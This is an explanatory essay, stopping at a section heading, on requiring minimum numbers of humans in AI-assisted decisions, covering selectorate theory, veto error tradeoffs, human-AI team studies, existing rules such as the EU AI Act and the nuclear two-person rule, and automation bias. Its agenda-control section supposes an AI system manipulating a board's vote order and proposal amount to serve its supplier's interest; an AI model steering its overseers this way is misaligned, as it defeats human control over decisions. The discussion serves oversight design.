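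Selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in office, explains why the number of people involved matters even when nobody is planning a coup. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the *selectorate* as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest set of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. It resembles a minimal decisive coalition, except that it keeps a leader in office instead of passing a motion.

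In their example, a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in society. If the leader needs ten supporters, each can receive $100 as a private reward, and all ten prefer that to the public good. If the leader needs a hundred supporters, the private reward falls to $10 each, and they prefer the public good. The two options are equal at fifty supporters, and below that number the leader does better by paying supporters privately than by providing the public good.

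Loyalty also depends on how easily the leader could replace a supporter. A challenger who wins power may prefer other allies to a supporter who defected. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in the new coalition is *W*/*S*, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With a coalition of 100 in a selectorate of 1,000, the chance is one in ten. If AI takes over enough work that the leader needs only ten people, the chance falls to one in a hundred, and those ten have strong reasons to stay loyal. The forum post *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* applies the theory to AI in this way and predicts that political systems will increasingly favour smaller groups.

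The theory has reasonable support from data on governments, mostly gathered by its own authors. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected to how some early tests handled control variables. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism and ran new tests, in which coalition size had the predicted and statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, found that a newer measure generally accounted for government policy better than eight standard indicators of regime type. All of these tests compare governments that depended on people, so they cannot show how a leader would behave after replacing most supporters with machines.

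*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects to arguments of this type because concentrated power alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Someone who predicts either must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Wider access to powerful AI also has dangers, since it may be harder to monitor. Part of the reply is that refusal is itself a means of correction, and replacing the people who could refuse removes it. Courts, elections and rival states might remain, but a court's rulings need someone to enforce them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, the panel put the chance that centralised power would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five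 years above 10%. That figure is an average of the experts' beliefs and is not based on a record of past cases.

A minimum number of human votes may not be the right remedy. People who stage a coup ignore charters, so the rule would have to apply to the work itself, for instance through weapons that fire only after several people have each entered a code. Much of the public's leverage also comes from outside any decision-making body. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review on automation and democracy, concludes that large-scale automation of labour and the inequality it could bring threaten democracies most. A human minimum on a cabinet committee would not restore the leverage workers lose when machines replace them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves emphasise other safeguards, including auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent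 suppliers.

Where dispersal does justify a minimum, the minimum has to be a large share of the people available. Suppose a commander needs ten of a hundred officers to carry out an illegal order, and each officer independently has a one-in-five chance of refusing. About eighty will obey, so the commander can find ten almost every time. If the order needs ninety of the hundred, eleven refusals are enough to stop it, and it fails more than 99% of the time. The officers must also decide independently, because a hundred who all follow the same general's lead offer little more protection than one.

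The main argument for a minimum differs among the high-stakes domains that Moon and Boudreaux name. A parliament mainly needs a majority of accountable members. A power grid needs enough engineers who can run it by hand, and an army needs many people who can each refuse orders. A single minimum for all three would be either too low for the army or unworkable for the grid.

### The price of a human veto

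Requiring human agreement also means accepting human mistakes, and the people on a board may be worse judges than the AI system. Suppose the system approves 5% of harmful proposals and 95% of good ones, while a person approves 20% of harmful proposals and 80% of good ones. If their errors are independent and a proposal needs both approvals, 1% of harmful proposals pass (0.05 × 0.20), but only 76% of good ones do (0.95 × 0.80).

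Whether the human veto is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious harmful proposals are. Out of 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful, the AI system alone passes 5 harmful ones and 855 good ones. With the veto, 1 harmful proposal and 684 good ones pass. The veto therefore stops 4 harmful proposals but also blocks 171 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful proposal is worth about 43 times as much as passing a good one. That could easily be true for a missile launch but not for an office lease. If half of all proposals were harmful, the required multiple would fall to just under five.

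Adding a second person with a veto worsens the tradeoff, while requiring a majority of several people improves it because one person's mistake no longer decides the outcome. The table uses the same error rates and assumes that everyone judges independently.

| Approval needed from | Harmful proposals that pass | Good proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| AI system only | 5% | 95% |
| AI system and one person | 1% | 76% |
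| AI system and both of two people | 0.2% | 61% |
| AI system and at least two of three people | 0.5% | 85% |
| AI system and at least three of five people | 0.3% | 89% |

A majority of five people beats a single human veto on both counts. The break-even ratio falls from 43 to about 10, so the accuracy objection is weaker against the majority that legitimacy requires than against a single veto. Dispersal requires a very high minimum, such as ninety approvals from a hundred people. If each person wrongly rejects one good proposal in five, that rule stops more than 99% of good proposals. It makes sense for few decisions other than launching weapons or suspending a constitution.

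The figures in the table assume that the person and the AI system make mistakes independently. If the person approves every harmful proposal that the AI system approves, perhaps by copying its answer, 5% of harmful proposals still pass, as they would without the veto. If the two never make the same mistake, no harmful proposal passes. In either case, with approval rates of 95% and 80% for good proposals, between 75% and 80% of good proposals pass. An organisation that adds a human veto can therefore be fairly sure how many good proposals the veto will block, but how many harmful ones it stops depends on whether the person judges independently.

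### How mixed teams have performed

Some evidence suggests that people and AI systems make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals with AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed systematically and tended to cancel out. Berger and colleagues consider this benefit well documented when a formula combines judgments that people and AI systems made independently.

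In most experiments, a person instead sees the AI system's answer and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and more than 95% of the systems it covers worked this way. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

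The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI system, but trailed the AI system by 0.54 when the system was better. In one set of tasks, people alone identified birds in images with 81% accuracy, the AI system with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the machine.

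These experiments predate most of the language models people use now, and the average loss did not appear in every period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But an early trial with a language model produced the same kind of loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it had a median score of 76%. Physicians without it had a median score of 74%, and the difference between the two groups of physicians was not statistically significant.

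The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When AI systems explained their advice but participants got no such feedback, combinations performed worse than the better party by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they performed better by 0.3, though the uncertainty range included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, a board could easily take the precaution of showing directors how their past votes and the AI system's turned out.

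*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger review of generative AI, reached a similar conclusion to the 2024 review. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers containing 1,955 results, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI system alone, people with AI performed 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better when people and AI systems divided the work, for example by handling separate sub-tasks, although the review cannot show that the division caused the improvement.

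Individual studies still find the opposite. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o answered 71% of questions correctly by itself, and people working with it did better. They improved on their own results even on questions the model could not solve, so they were not just adopting its answers. A much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39% alone but also helped people considerably, and the gap between the two models was smaller when people worked with them. GPT-4o is now an old model, however, and if the 2024 pattern holds, combinations will fall further behind AI alone as AI systems increasingly outperform the people reviewing their work.

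The most promising arrangement for a participation threshold seems to be having people record their votes before they see the AI system's. This is closer to the independent judgments behind the table and the diagnostic study than to the advice-taking experiments. But it takes longer, which matters when competitors or events force a quick decision. All of these comparisons also need a measure of success that the researchers chose in advance. That works for a diagnosis, which is right or wrong, but when a board decides whether to close a hospital, part of the disagreement is about whose losses should count most.

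## Rules that already fix a number of people

European Union law requires two people to judge one kind of AI output separately before anyone acts on it. Older rules fix the number of pilots who fly an airliner, licensed operators who run a reactor and people required around a nuclear weapon. Many countries also reserve seats on company boards for humans. Regulators have had to decide more than once whether better technology justified a lower number, and their answers have differed.

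### Two people to confirm a match

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. The Act normally does not specify how many overseers are needed, and requires only that oversight suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* contains one exception, in paragraph 5, covering remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An organisation using one may not act or decide on the basis of a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both need "the necessary competence, training and authority", but the Act does not require a licence or an exam.

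An explanatory passage at the start of the Act (a recital) justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match, but doesn't explain why two people are enough. The two may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The system's logs must record who did the checking, so an inspector can later find out whether two people were involved.

The wording does not settle what happens when somebody refuses to confirm. Suppose a shop's cameras match a customer to a list of banned people, and each guard, judging independently, would wrongly confirm one false match in five. If two particular guards must both confirm, 4% of false matches get through. But if the manager can ask up to five guards until two confirm, about 26% get through, more than the 20% that a single guard would let through. To prevent this, the shop would have to name the two guards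 in advance or treat one refusal as final.

The two people also only confirm a person's identity. One manager can then decide alone whether to call the police, and the Act's two-person rule would not stop the shop from leaving that decision to software.

The rule covers only biometric identification, so it does not apply to a passport gate that checks whether a traveller matches the photograph in the passport. That check is biometric *verification*, a one-to-one comparison. The Act as a whole also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

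The largest exemption covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person requirement does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, and without such a law it needs two confirmations. The recital refers only to the "specificities" of these areas, but speed is one likely reason, since an officer who waits for a colleague may lose a suspect in a crowd. However, someone can lose their liberty if police act on a false match, so the exemption removes the second check where mistakes can do the most harm. Other provisions still forbid police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, so an exempt force needs some human judgement, though not necessarily from two people.

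The duty does not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this group of high-risk systems. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the start to 2 December 2027 but kept the two-person wording. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

### Directors who must be human

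Company law usually reserves board seats for people by defining who may hold one. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs about two thirds of the Fortune 500, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. An AI system therefore cannot be a director, so any group of directors with enough votes to make a decision on a Delaware board consists entirely of people.

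Delaware's requirement that corporate directors be human can be met with very few people. A board can have a single director. On a larger board, the bylaws can lower the quorum, the number of directors who must take part for a vote to be valid, to a third of the seats. Three directors of a nine-seat board could then hold a meeting, and two of them could pass a motion. The requirement also applies only to corporations. A Delaware limited liability company can be managed by another company, although there is usually a person further up the chain of management.

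The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. This guarantees a human a seat on the board but no influence over its decisions, so it is not a participation threshold. On a board with one human and two corporate directors, for example, the corporate directors can outvote the human every time.

### SKAI's seat in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's company law looks as strict as Delaware's, so it is hard to explain why SKAI was appointed to the sovereign wealth fund's board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that the law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons as directors. A separate law governs the fund, but it contains no eligibility rule, and company law applies unless the fund's law provides otherwise.

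The fund defended the appointment in a written response to an association of minority shareholders, citing a provision under which the government, as sole shareholder, elects the board. Ospanov replies that this provision doesn't settle who can be a director, only who chooses them. The fund's reading might also allow companies to sit on the board, which Kazakhstan's domestic law does not allow. The fund's own account of its selection process, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, helps Ospanov's case because it bases the criteria for directors on the same joint-stock companies law.

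Even if the appointment breaks the law, few people can challenge it. A director who voted against a decision or missed the meeting can challenge that decision in court if the board broke the required procedures. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that infringes its own or the company's rights, but the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Ospanov focuses on the risk to outside investors rather than disputing the appointment itself, because the board sets the terms of bond issues and approves large purchases. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision that SKAI took part in.

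Official descriptions of SKAI's seat have become more modest. In September 2025 the fund notified the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. The fund's list of directors at the end of that year names four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI only as a member. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a 2026 draft listing document for the national railway company the fund owns, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis".

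It is still unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum. The stock exchange, KASE, seems to count it as a person. It reported a board of six in *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), just before SKAI joined, and a board of "eight people" that December in *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025). Only one human joined in between, so the eighth member was SKAI.

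The answer would matter at a poorly attended meeting. Suppose the quorum on an eight-seat board is four. If SKAI counts, three people and SKAI can hold a valid meeting, and two of those people can pass a motion with SKAI's vote. If SKAI counts toward neither the quorum nor the vote, at least four people must take part and at least three must agree.

Absentee voting raises a further difficulty. Directors vote by sending in ballots, and the vote is valid only if enough arrive in time to form a quorum. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot, since an employee who signed it might be exercising a director's functions by delegation, which Kazakh law forbids. This question has almost certainly come up already. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election on 26 September 2025 and the end of the year.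 The board held only five meetings in person in all of 2025 and the other sixteen by absentee vote, so at least one of SKAI's six must have been an absentee vote.

There is no public sign that SKAI's vote has ever changed a result. The board decides by simple majority, and for most of that period it consisted of six people and SKAI. With everyone voting, SKAI could have changed a result only if the people had split three to three. That seems unlikely on a board that the prime minister chairs and the government appoints. The fund's account of the meetings lists each member's attendance but no vote counts, so outsiders cannot check.

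SKAI's independence is also doubtful. Ospanov notes that human operators must upload its documents and configure its participation in meetings. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people will set its prompts and that the public will never learn how they worded them. If those people report to the fund's chief executive, who is also a director, one person could influence two of the seven votes. A company can avoid this problem and still use AI analysis in the boardroom by not giving the AI a vote, as Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company did when it appointed the AI system Aiden Insight as an observer.

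The fund also planned to use AI well beyond the board, announcing in Samruk-Kazyna's *Message from the Chairman of the Management Board* that AI would be involved in 70% of management decisions within two years. SKAI was still on the board in spring 2026, when KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) again included it in the total of eight members.

*Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that the authorities detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on 11 November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. On 1 December, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and ordered reform proposals within a month, and the fund got a new chief executive the same day. Zhakupov had praised SKAI's appointment as a "quantum leap", and the new management may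 see less reason to continue the pilot.

### Two pilots

Airline rules in the EU and the US require at least two pilots. The EU minimum applies to commercial flights made on instruments or at night, by all jets and by turboprops with more than nine passenger seats. Each pilot needs a licence and a qualification for the type of aircraft. Since 2013 the US has also required the second pilot to hold an airline transport certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying.

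The required number of pilots depends on workload and on the risk that one pilot falls ill. An aircraft maker has to show that the crew can manage the work, and for airliners this includes when one pilot is incapacitated. Exceptions include certain small business jets, which one person may fly on private flights. On an airliner in cruise, a pilot may also leave the cockpit briefly, and European rules let one pilot nap in the seat while the other flies.

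The minimum used to be higher on many large airliners, which carried a flight engineer to manage the engines and fuel. When manufacturers designed new jets without one, the US pilots' union objected, and President Ronald Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. The task force concluded in 1981 that safety did not justify a third crew member on the new aircraft. It could draw on years of experience with smaller jets, such as the Boeing 737, that airlines already flew with two pilots.

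The next proposed reduction had no such record to support it. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested outside the cockpit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea and published the results in 2025. The study found insufficient evidence that, in today's cockpits, such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots. The researchers were concerned that nobody might notice if the lone pilot became incapacitated or fell asleep, and that a pilot who had just woken up might be too groggy to take over. The two pilots would also be unable to cross-check each other, and toilet breaks would be a problem. The finding could change if future cockpits can reliably detect and handle these situations.

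Airliners have two pilots so that either can fly the aircraft alone if necessary, but this also means that either can crash it without the other's consent. In March 2015 the first officer of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. EASA then recommended that at least two people be in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot stepped out, a flight attendant could take the second place and open the door for the pilot's return, but could not be expected to recognise a dangerous autopilot setting. In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and allowed airlines to rely on their own risk assessments.

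### Licensed operators at a reactor

US reactor rules specify how many people are needed and where they must be. At a site with one reactor, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require four licensed operators on each shift while it is running, at least two of them with a senior licence. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a second licensed person must be at the controls. The NRC examines and licenses each operator. It adopted these staffing levels in 1983, after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where operators misread the reactor's state and cut back its emergency cooling.

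The exceptions are narrow. Plants can typically run a shift one person short for up to two hours if somebody is unexpectedly absent. In an emergency, staff may depart from the licence conditions when they need to protect the public and the licence offers no adequate way to do so. A senior operator must approve the departure first, so even this exception requires at least one person.

NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors, asked the NRC to accept a much smaller crew for running up to twelve reactors from one control room, an arrangement the staffing table does not cover. It had originally planned on six licensed operators, but after simulator trials with smaller crews, the NRC approved three in 2021. That is one operator for every four reactors, compared with four operators for a single reactor under the table. The comparison exaggerates the change, because twelve of these reactors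 produce roughly as much power as one large conventional reactor. In October 2024 the NRC proposed letting any plant with a new design justify its own staffing plan instead of following the fixed table.

The NRC could accept fewer people partly because NuScale's reactors can shut down and cool themselves without operator action. An airliner still has to land if its only pilot collapses. A small crew is less dangerous when the machine can stop safely on its own, which probably helps explain the different outcomes, along with the quality of the evidence.

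Both regulators also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a lower number. A participation threshold could include the same condition. A ministry that wanted to reduce the required number of officials from five to three would first have to show in realistic trials that three could do the work, including when the AI system fails. Without this condition, an organisation may lower the minimum whenever it is inconvenient.

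### Two people and a nuclear weapon

The US military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or certain of its components. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task and must pass a continuing assessment of their reliability. The rule is meant to stop one person from stealing, damaging or using a weapon, through malice or by mistake.

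The requirement that each person understand the task is stricter than the cockpit recommendation after the Germanwings crash. A second person who can't tell maintenance from sabotage would count towards the required number but provide little protection. This suggests that an official who can't follow an AI system's recommendation should not count towards the minimum, however senior they are.

The launch equipment for US Minuteman missiles, which are kept in underground silos, is built so that an immediate launch takes at least four people. Two officers in a launch centre must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate. An immediate launch also needs a command from a second launch centre, so an attacker who corrupted one whole crew still could not carry it out.

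The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The officers check that the order is authentic and carry it out, but they have no authority to reject a valid order because they think it unwise. A launch therefore needs at least four people to turn the switches but only one to make the decision. An officer could still refuse, as in the argument about dispersed power, but would be disobeying an order. Rules on AI in military decisions raise the same question of which step the required people control.

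### What happens when someone is missing

A minimum number of people is easiest to enforce when nothing can happen without them. The rules differ most in what one person can do alone and what happens if the others are absent.

| Rule | What one person can do alone | If the required number is not there |
|---|---|---|
| EU remote identification | Nothing based on the match | The organisation may not act on it |
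| Delaware board of several directors | Normally nothing | A vote without a quorum is invalid |
| Airliner | Fly the aircraft | It may not depart; in flight, the remaining pilot lands it |
| US reactor | Shut it down | The plant has a short time to fill the gap |
| Minuteman launch | Nothing | No immediate launch |

Missile launch systems are physically designed to prevent a launch by fewer than the minimum number of people, whereas a legal ban depends on someone discovering a breach later. A shop that bans a customer after only one guard has checked the match has broken the law, but the customer may never know that a second guard should have checked it. The logs help only if someone inspects them. Software could enforce the rule more directly by hiding the match from everyone except the two checkers until both have confirmed it.

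Inaction is a poor default when it is dangerous. If two people had to approve every change on a power grid, a fault could spread before the second one responded. Aviation handles this by checking the crew before departure and letting the remaining pilot act in an emergency. A grid operator could likewise require several people to approve the emergency plan in advance, then let the system carry it out.

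The rule also has to define clearly who counts. The NRC's rule is easy to inspect because each operator has a personal licence and a required location. The AI Act asks for "necessary competence", which leaves an employer free to decide that a short course is enough. Kazakhstan's requirement of a natural person is very clear, but the shareholder with the strongest right to challenge a breach is the one that chose SKAI. An enforceable minimum therefore needs a complainant who does not benefit from breaking it, such as an independent regulator or the people affected by the decision.

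Checking whether two people judge independently is harder than checking whether they hold a licence. The AI Act requires separate verification, but both checkers know that the system has already found a match, and they may work for the same manager. Minuteman crews work in different launch centres, which makes it harder for one person to pressure all four crew members. As a simpler precaution, a board or control room could take the second person from another department and record that person's answer before revealing the first. The record would show that two people had answered separately, but not how carefully either had looked.

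## People who take part without deciding

A motion can win every human vote that a charter requires even when an AI system has settled the outcome. The system may have chosen what people vote on (AI agenda control), or people may have approved its advice without checking it (automation bias). Lawmakers in the UK, Colorado and California have recently tried to define when a person takes a real part in a decision, and their tests suggest whose votes should count towards a minimum.

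### Choosing the order of the votes

Suppose three directors have the circular preferences from the discussion of Arrow's theorem (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An AI system without a vote draws up the agenda. The directors first vote between two of the options, then between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
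| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The option that the system leaves until last always wins. Two of the three directors support each result, so all three would meet a minimum of two human votes.

The results in the table are for directors who vote for whichever option they prefer at each step, but directors might instead look ahead. If the system holds back A, the director who ranks B, C, A can see that B would lose the final to A, and can make C win by voting for it in the first round. When all three directors look ahead, holding back A produces C, holding back B produces A, and holding back C produces B. Whoever sets the order can therefore still pick the winner, if they know the directors' preferences and correctly predict how they will vote. An AI system that reads the directors' papers and correspondence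 may be better at this than a human secretary would be.

Circles like this one are not very common when there are few options. If three people rank three options at random, a circle appears in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Adding options makes a circle more likely. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when options differ in several respects, whoever controls the agenda can usually lead majority voters to almost any outcome through a series of votes. Michael Levine and Charles Plott reported in 1977 that they had designed an agenda to steer their own flying club towards the aircraft they preferred, and the club bought them. In their later laboratory experiments, the agenda strongly influenced the outcome but did not always determine it.

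No circle can arise if the directors disagree only about an amount, each prefers figures closer to their own ideal, and their number is odd. In that case, the agenda-setter has another source of power.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

In 1978 the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal modelled a vote in which one party makes a proposal and the voters can only accept it or reject it in favour of a default. A voter accepts any proposal closer to their ideal than the default is. Under majority rule the outcome depends on the median voter, whose ideal has as many others above it as below. If the median ideal is *m* and the default is a lower amount *q*, any proposal between *q* and 2*m* − *q* passes. The proposer chooses the one they like best in that range.

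Suppose five directors want to spend 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 million on a project. An AI system drafts the only proposal, and if the directors reject it, spending will be 30 million. The system favours 100 million, perhaps because its supplier would do some of the work. The median director wants 60 million. Rejection would leave spending 30 million short of that, so this director will accept any proposal below 90 million. The system proposes 89 million. The directors who want 60, 70 and 80 million vote for it, and the board spends more than any of the five wanted.

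The table gives the amount the system can obtain, in whole millions, for different defaults and different numbers of human votes required.

| Spending if the proposal fails | Three votes needed | Four votes needed | Five votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| 30 | 89 | 69 | 49 |
| 50 | 69 | 50 | 50 |

A higher minimum restrains the agenda-setter here, because the proposal has to satisfy a more reluctant director. It also makes the default harder to leave. With a default of 50 million and four votes needed, nothing else can pass. A bad default helps the agenda-setter much more than a low minimum does. Romer and Rosenthal applied their model to school budgets in Oregon, where some districts would have had too little money to keep their schools open if voters rejected the proposed budget. Officials in those districts could ask for more than the typical voter wanted. An AI system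 would gain the same advantage if it could let a contract lapse just before a vote.

The right to amend removes most of this power. If any director can propose another figure and the board votes on it, 60 million beats every alternative, whatever the system drafted. So a charter that protects human decisions should let people amend proposals and add their own, as well as vote.

The power to amend proposals doesn't help with those that nobody has seen. In the invented fund, the AI system passed four of forty proposals to the board each quarter. The directors could also call up four of the other thirty-six at random. If they would have wanted to consider six of those thirty-six each quarter, they would have a 53% chance of finding at least one in a single quarter and a 95% chance within a year. The sample would not recover every proposal the system filtered out, but it would give the directors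 a way to find out whether the filter suits them.

### Shaping how a group describes its options

AI systems can also affect a decision before anyone drafts an agenda, while the group is still working out how to describe the problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested this with a picture game. In each round, randomly paired participants independently described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar the two were. After 40 rounds, the researchers measured how alike the whole group's descriptions had become. Language-model agents made up 0%, 12.5%, 33.3%, 50% or 75% of each group.

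As the share of agents grew, agreement rose, then fell, then rose again. People-only groups had an average similarity of 0.695. When one in eight participants was an agent, agreement was 8% higher, and the agents mostly adapted to the people. It was 23% lower when agents were a third of the group and 15% lower when they were half, because neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75% agents, it recovered to 0.725, but by then the people were adopting the agents' way of describing the shape.

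The kind of description a group agreed on varied with its share of agents. With few agents, about 80% of the expressions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit. When agents made up 75% of the group, only 5% did, and the group talked about triangles and squares. Even when agents made up only a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary.

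Chen and colleagues attribute this to how alike the agents were from the start and how little they changed. People adopted more of their partners' wording in the early rounds. They resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but stopped resisting as it became the group's norm. When the researchers told the agents to keep their own descriptions, agreement fell by another 10%, and the ratio of the agents' influence over concepts to their influence over words more than doubled. A smaller model had much less effect.

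Nobody in this game voted, set an agenda or had anything at stake, and there was no correct description, so the results cannot show that a board would make different decisions. But they do give a reason to think that AI systems with a third of the seats might have more than a third of the influence. For example, if a fund's AI members described every proposal in terms of expected return, the directors might stop talking about the town that depends on a power station, even though nobody had taken it off the agenda.

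### Approving without checking

People who control their own agenda may still follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
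|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but were still wrong in more than half of the cases.

Training in the use of AI does not reliably prevent the problem. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each received 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but were free to ignore them and had other reference material. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found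 that people neglect to check automation when they have several tasks to do, as SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) also recounts. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals.

Some reviewers do catch the machine's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers saw computer-generated risk scores, some of which were wrong because of a technical fault. They were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, even though overriding the system could require a supervisor's approval. They had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. The most plausible explanation is that they noticed when a score did not fit what they already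 knew.

A human veto stops far fewer harmful proposals when the person often copies the AI system's judgment. With the error rates used earlier (5% of harmful proposals wrongly approved by the AI system, 20% by an independent person), 1% of harmful proposals pass when both must approve. If the person instead copies the system in 75% of cases and judges independently in the rest, 0.05 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20), or 4%, pass. The person then stops one in five of the system's wrong approvals, down from four in five.

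Copying also leads the same reviewer to block fewer good proposals, raising the share that pass from 76% to 90%. A manager who sees only faster approvals and fewer complaints could easily mistake the copying for an improvement.

Requiring a majority of several people normally protects well against one person's errors, but it fails when each of them copies the AI system's answer often enough. The table shows the share of harmful proposals that pass when a proposal needs approval from the AI system and from either one person or at least three out of five people. Each person decides separately when to copy.

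| Cases in which each person copies | One person | At least three of five people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 75% | 4.0% | 4.7% |

When reviewers copy the system's decision in more than three eighths of cases, each is more likely than not to approve a harmful proposal that the system has approved. A majority vote then makes approval even more likely, so five reviewers do worse than one. A board has to reduce copying before adding members will protect against these errors.

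### What a low override rate means

The override rate, which Boudreaux suggested tracking, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the AI system approves 860, of which 5 are harmful. An independent reviewer rejects 4 of those 5 and 171 good ones, an override rate of 20%. The reviewer who copies the AI's decision three times out of four rejects about 44 proposals, or 5%, and catches one harmful proposal.

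A more skilled reviewer who never copies could have the same override rate by catching four of the five harmful proposals and wrongly rejecting 40 good ones. An auditor who saw only the 5% rate could not tell these two reviewers apart. The rate will also fall if the AI system improves, because there will be less to correct.

A high override rate does not prove that people are paying attention either. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety alerts. Many of the alerts were unimportant, and a doctor who dismisses them all out of habit will have a very high override rate without checking anything.

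Planting known errors would be a better test. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If a board's staff planted twenty harmful proposals among the system's recommendations, the independent reviewer in this example would reject about sixteen of them, and the one who mostly copies would reject about four. The planted cases have to resemble the system's real mistakes, which is difficult if nobody knows what those are.

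### Legal tests of real involvement

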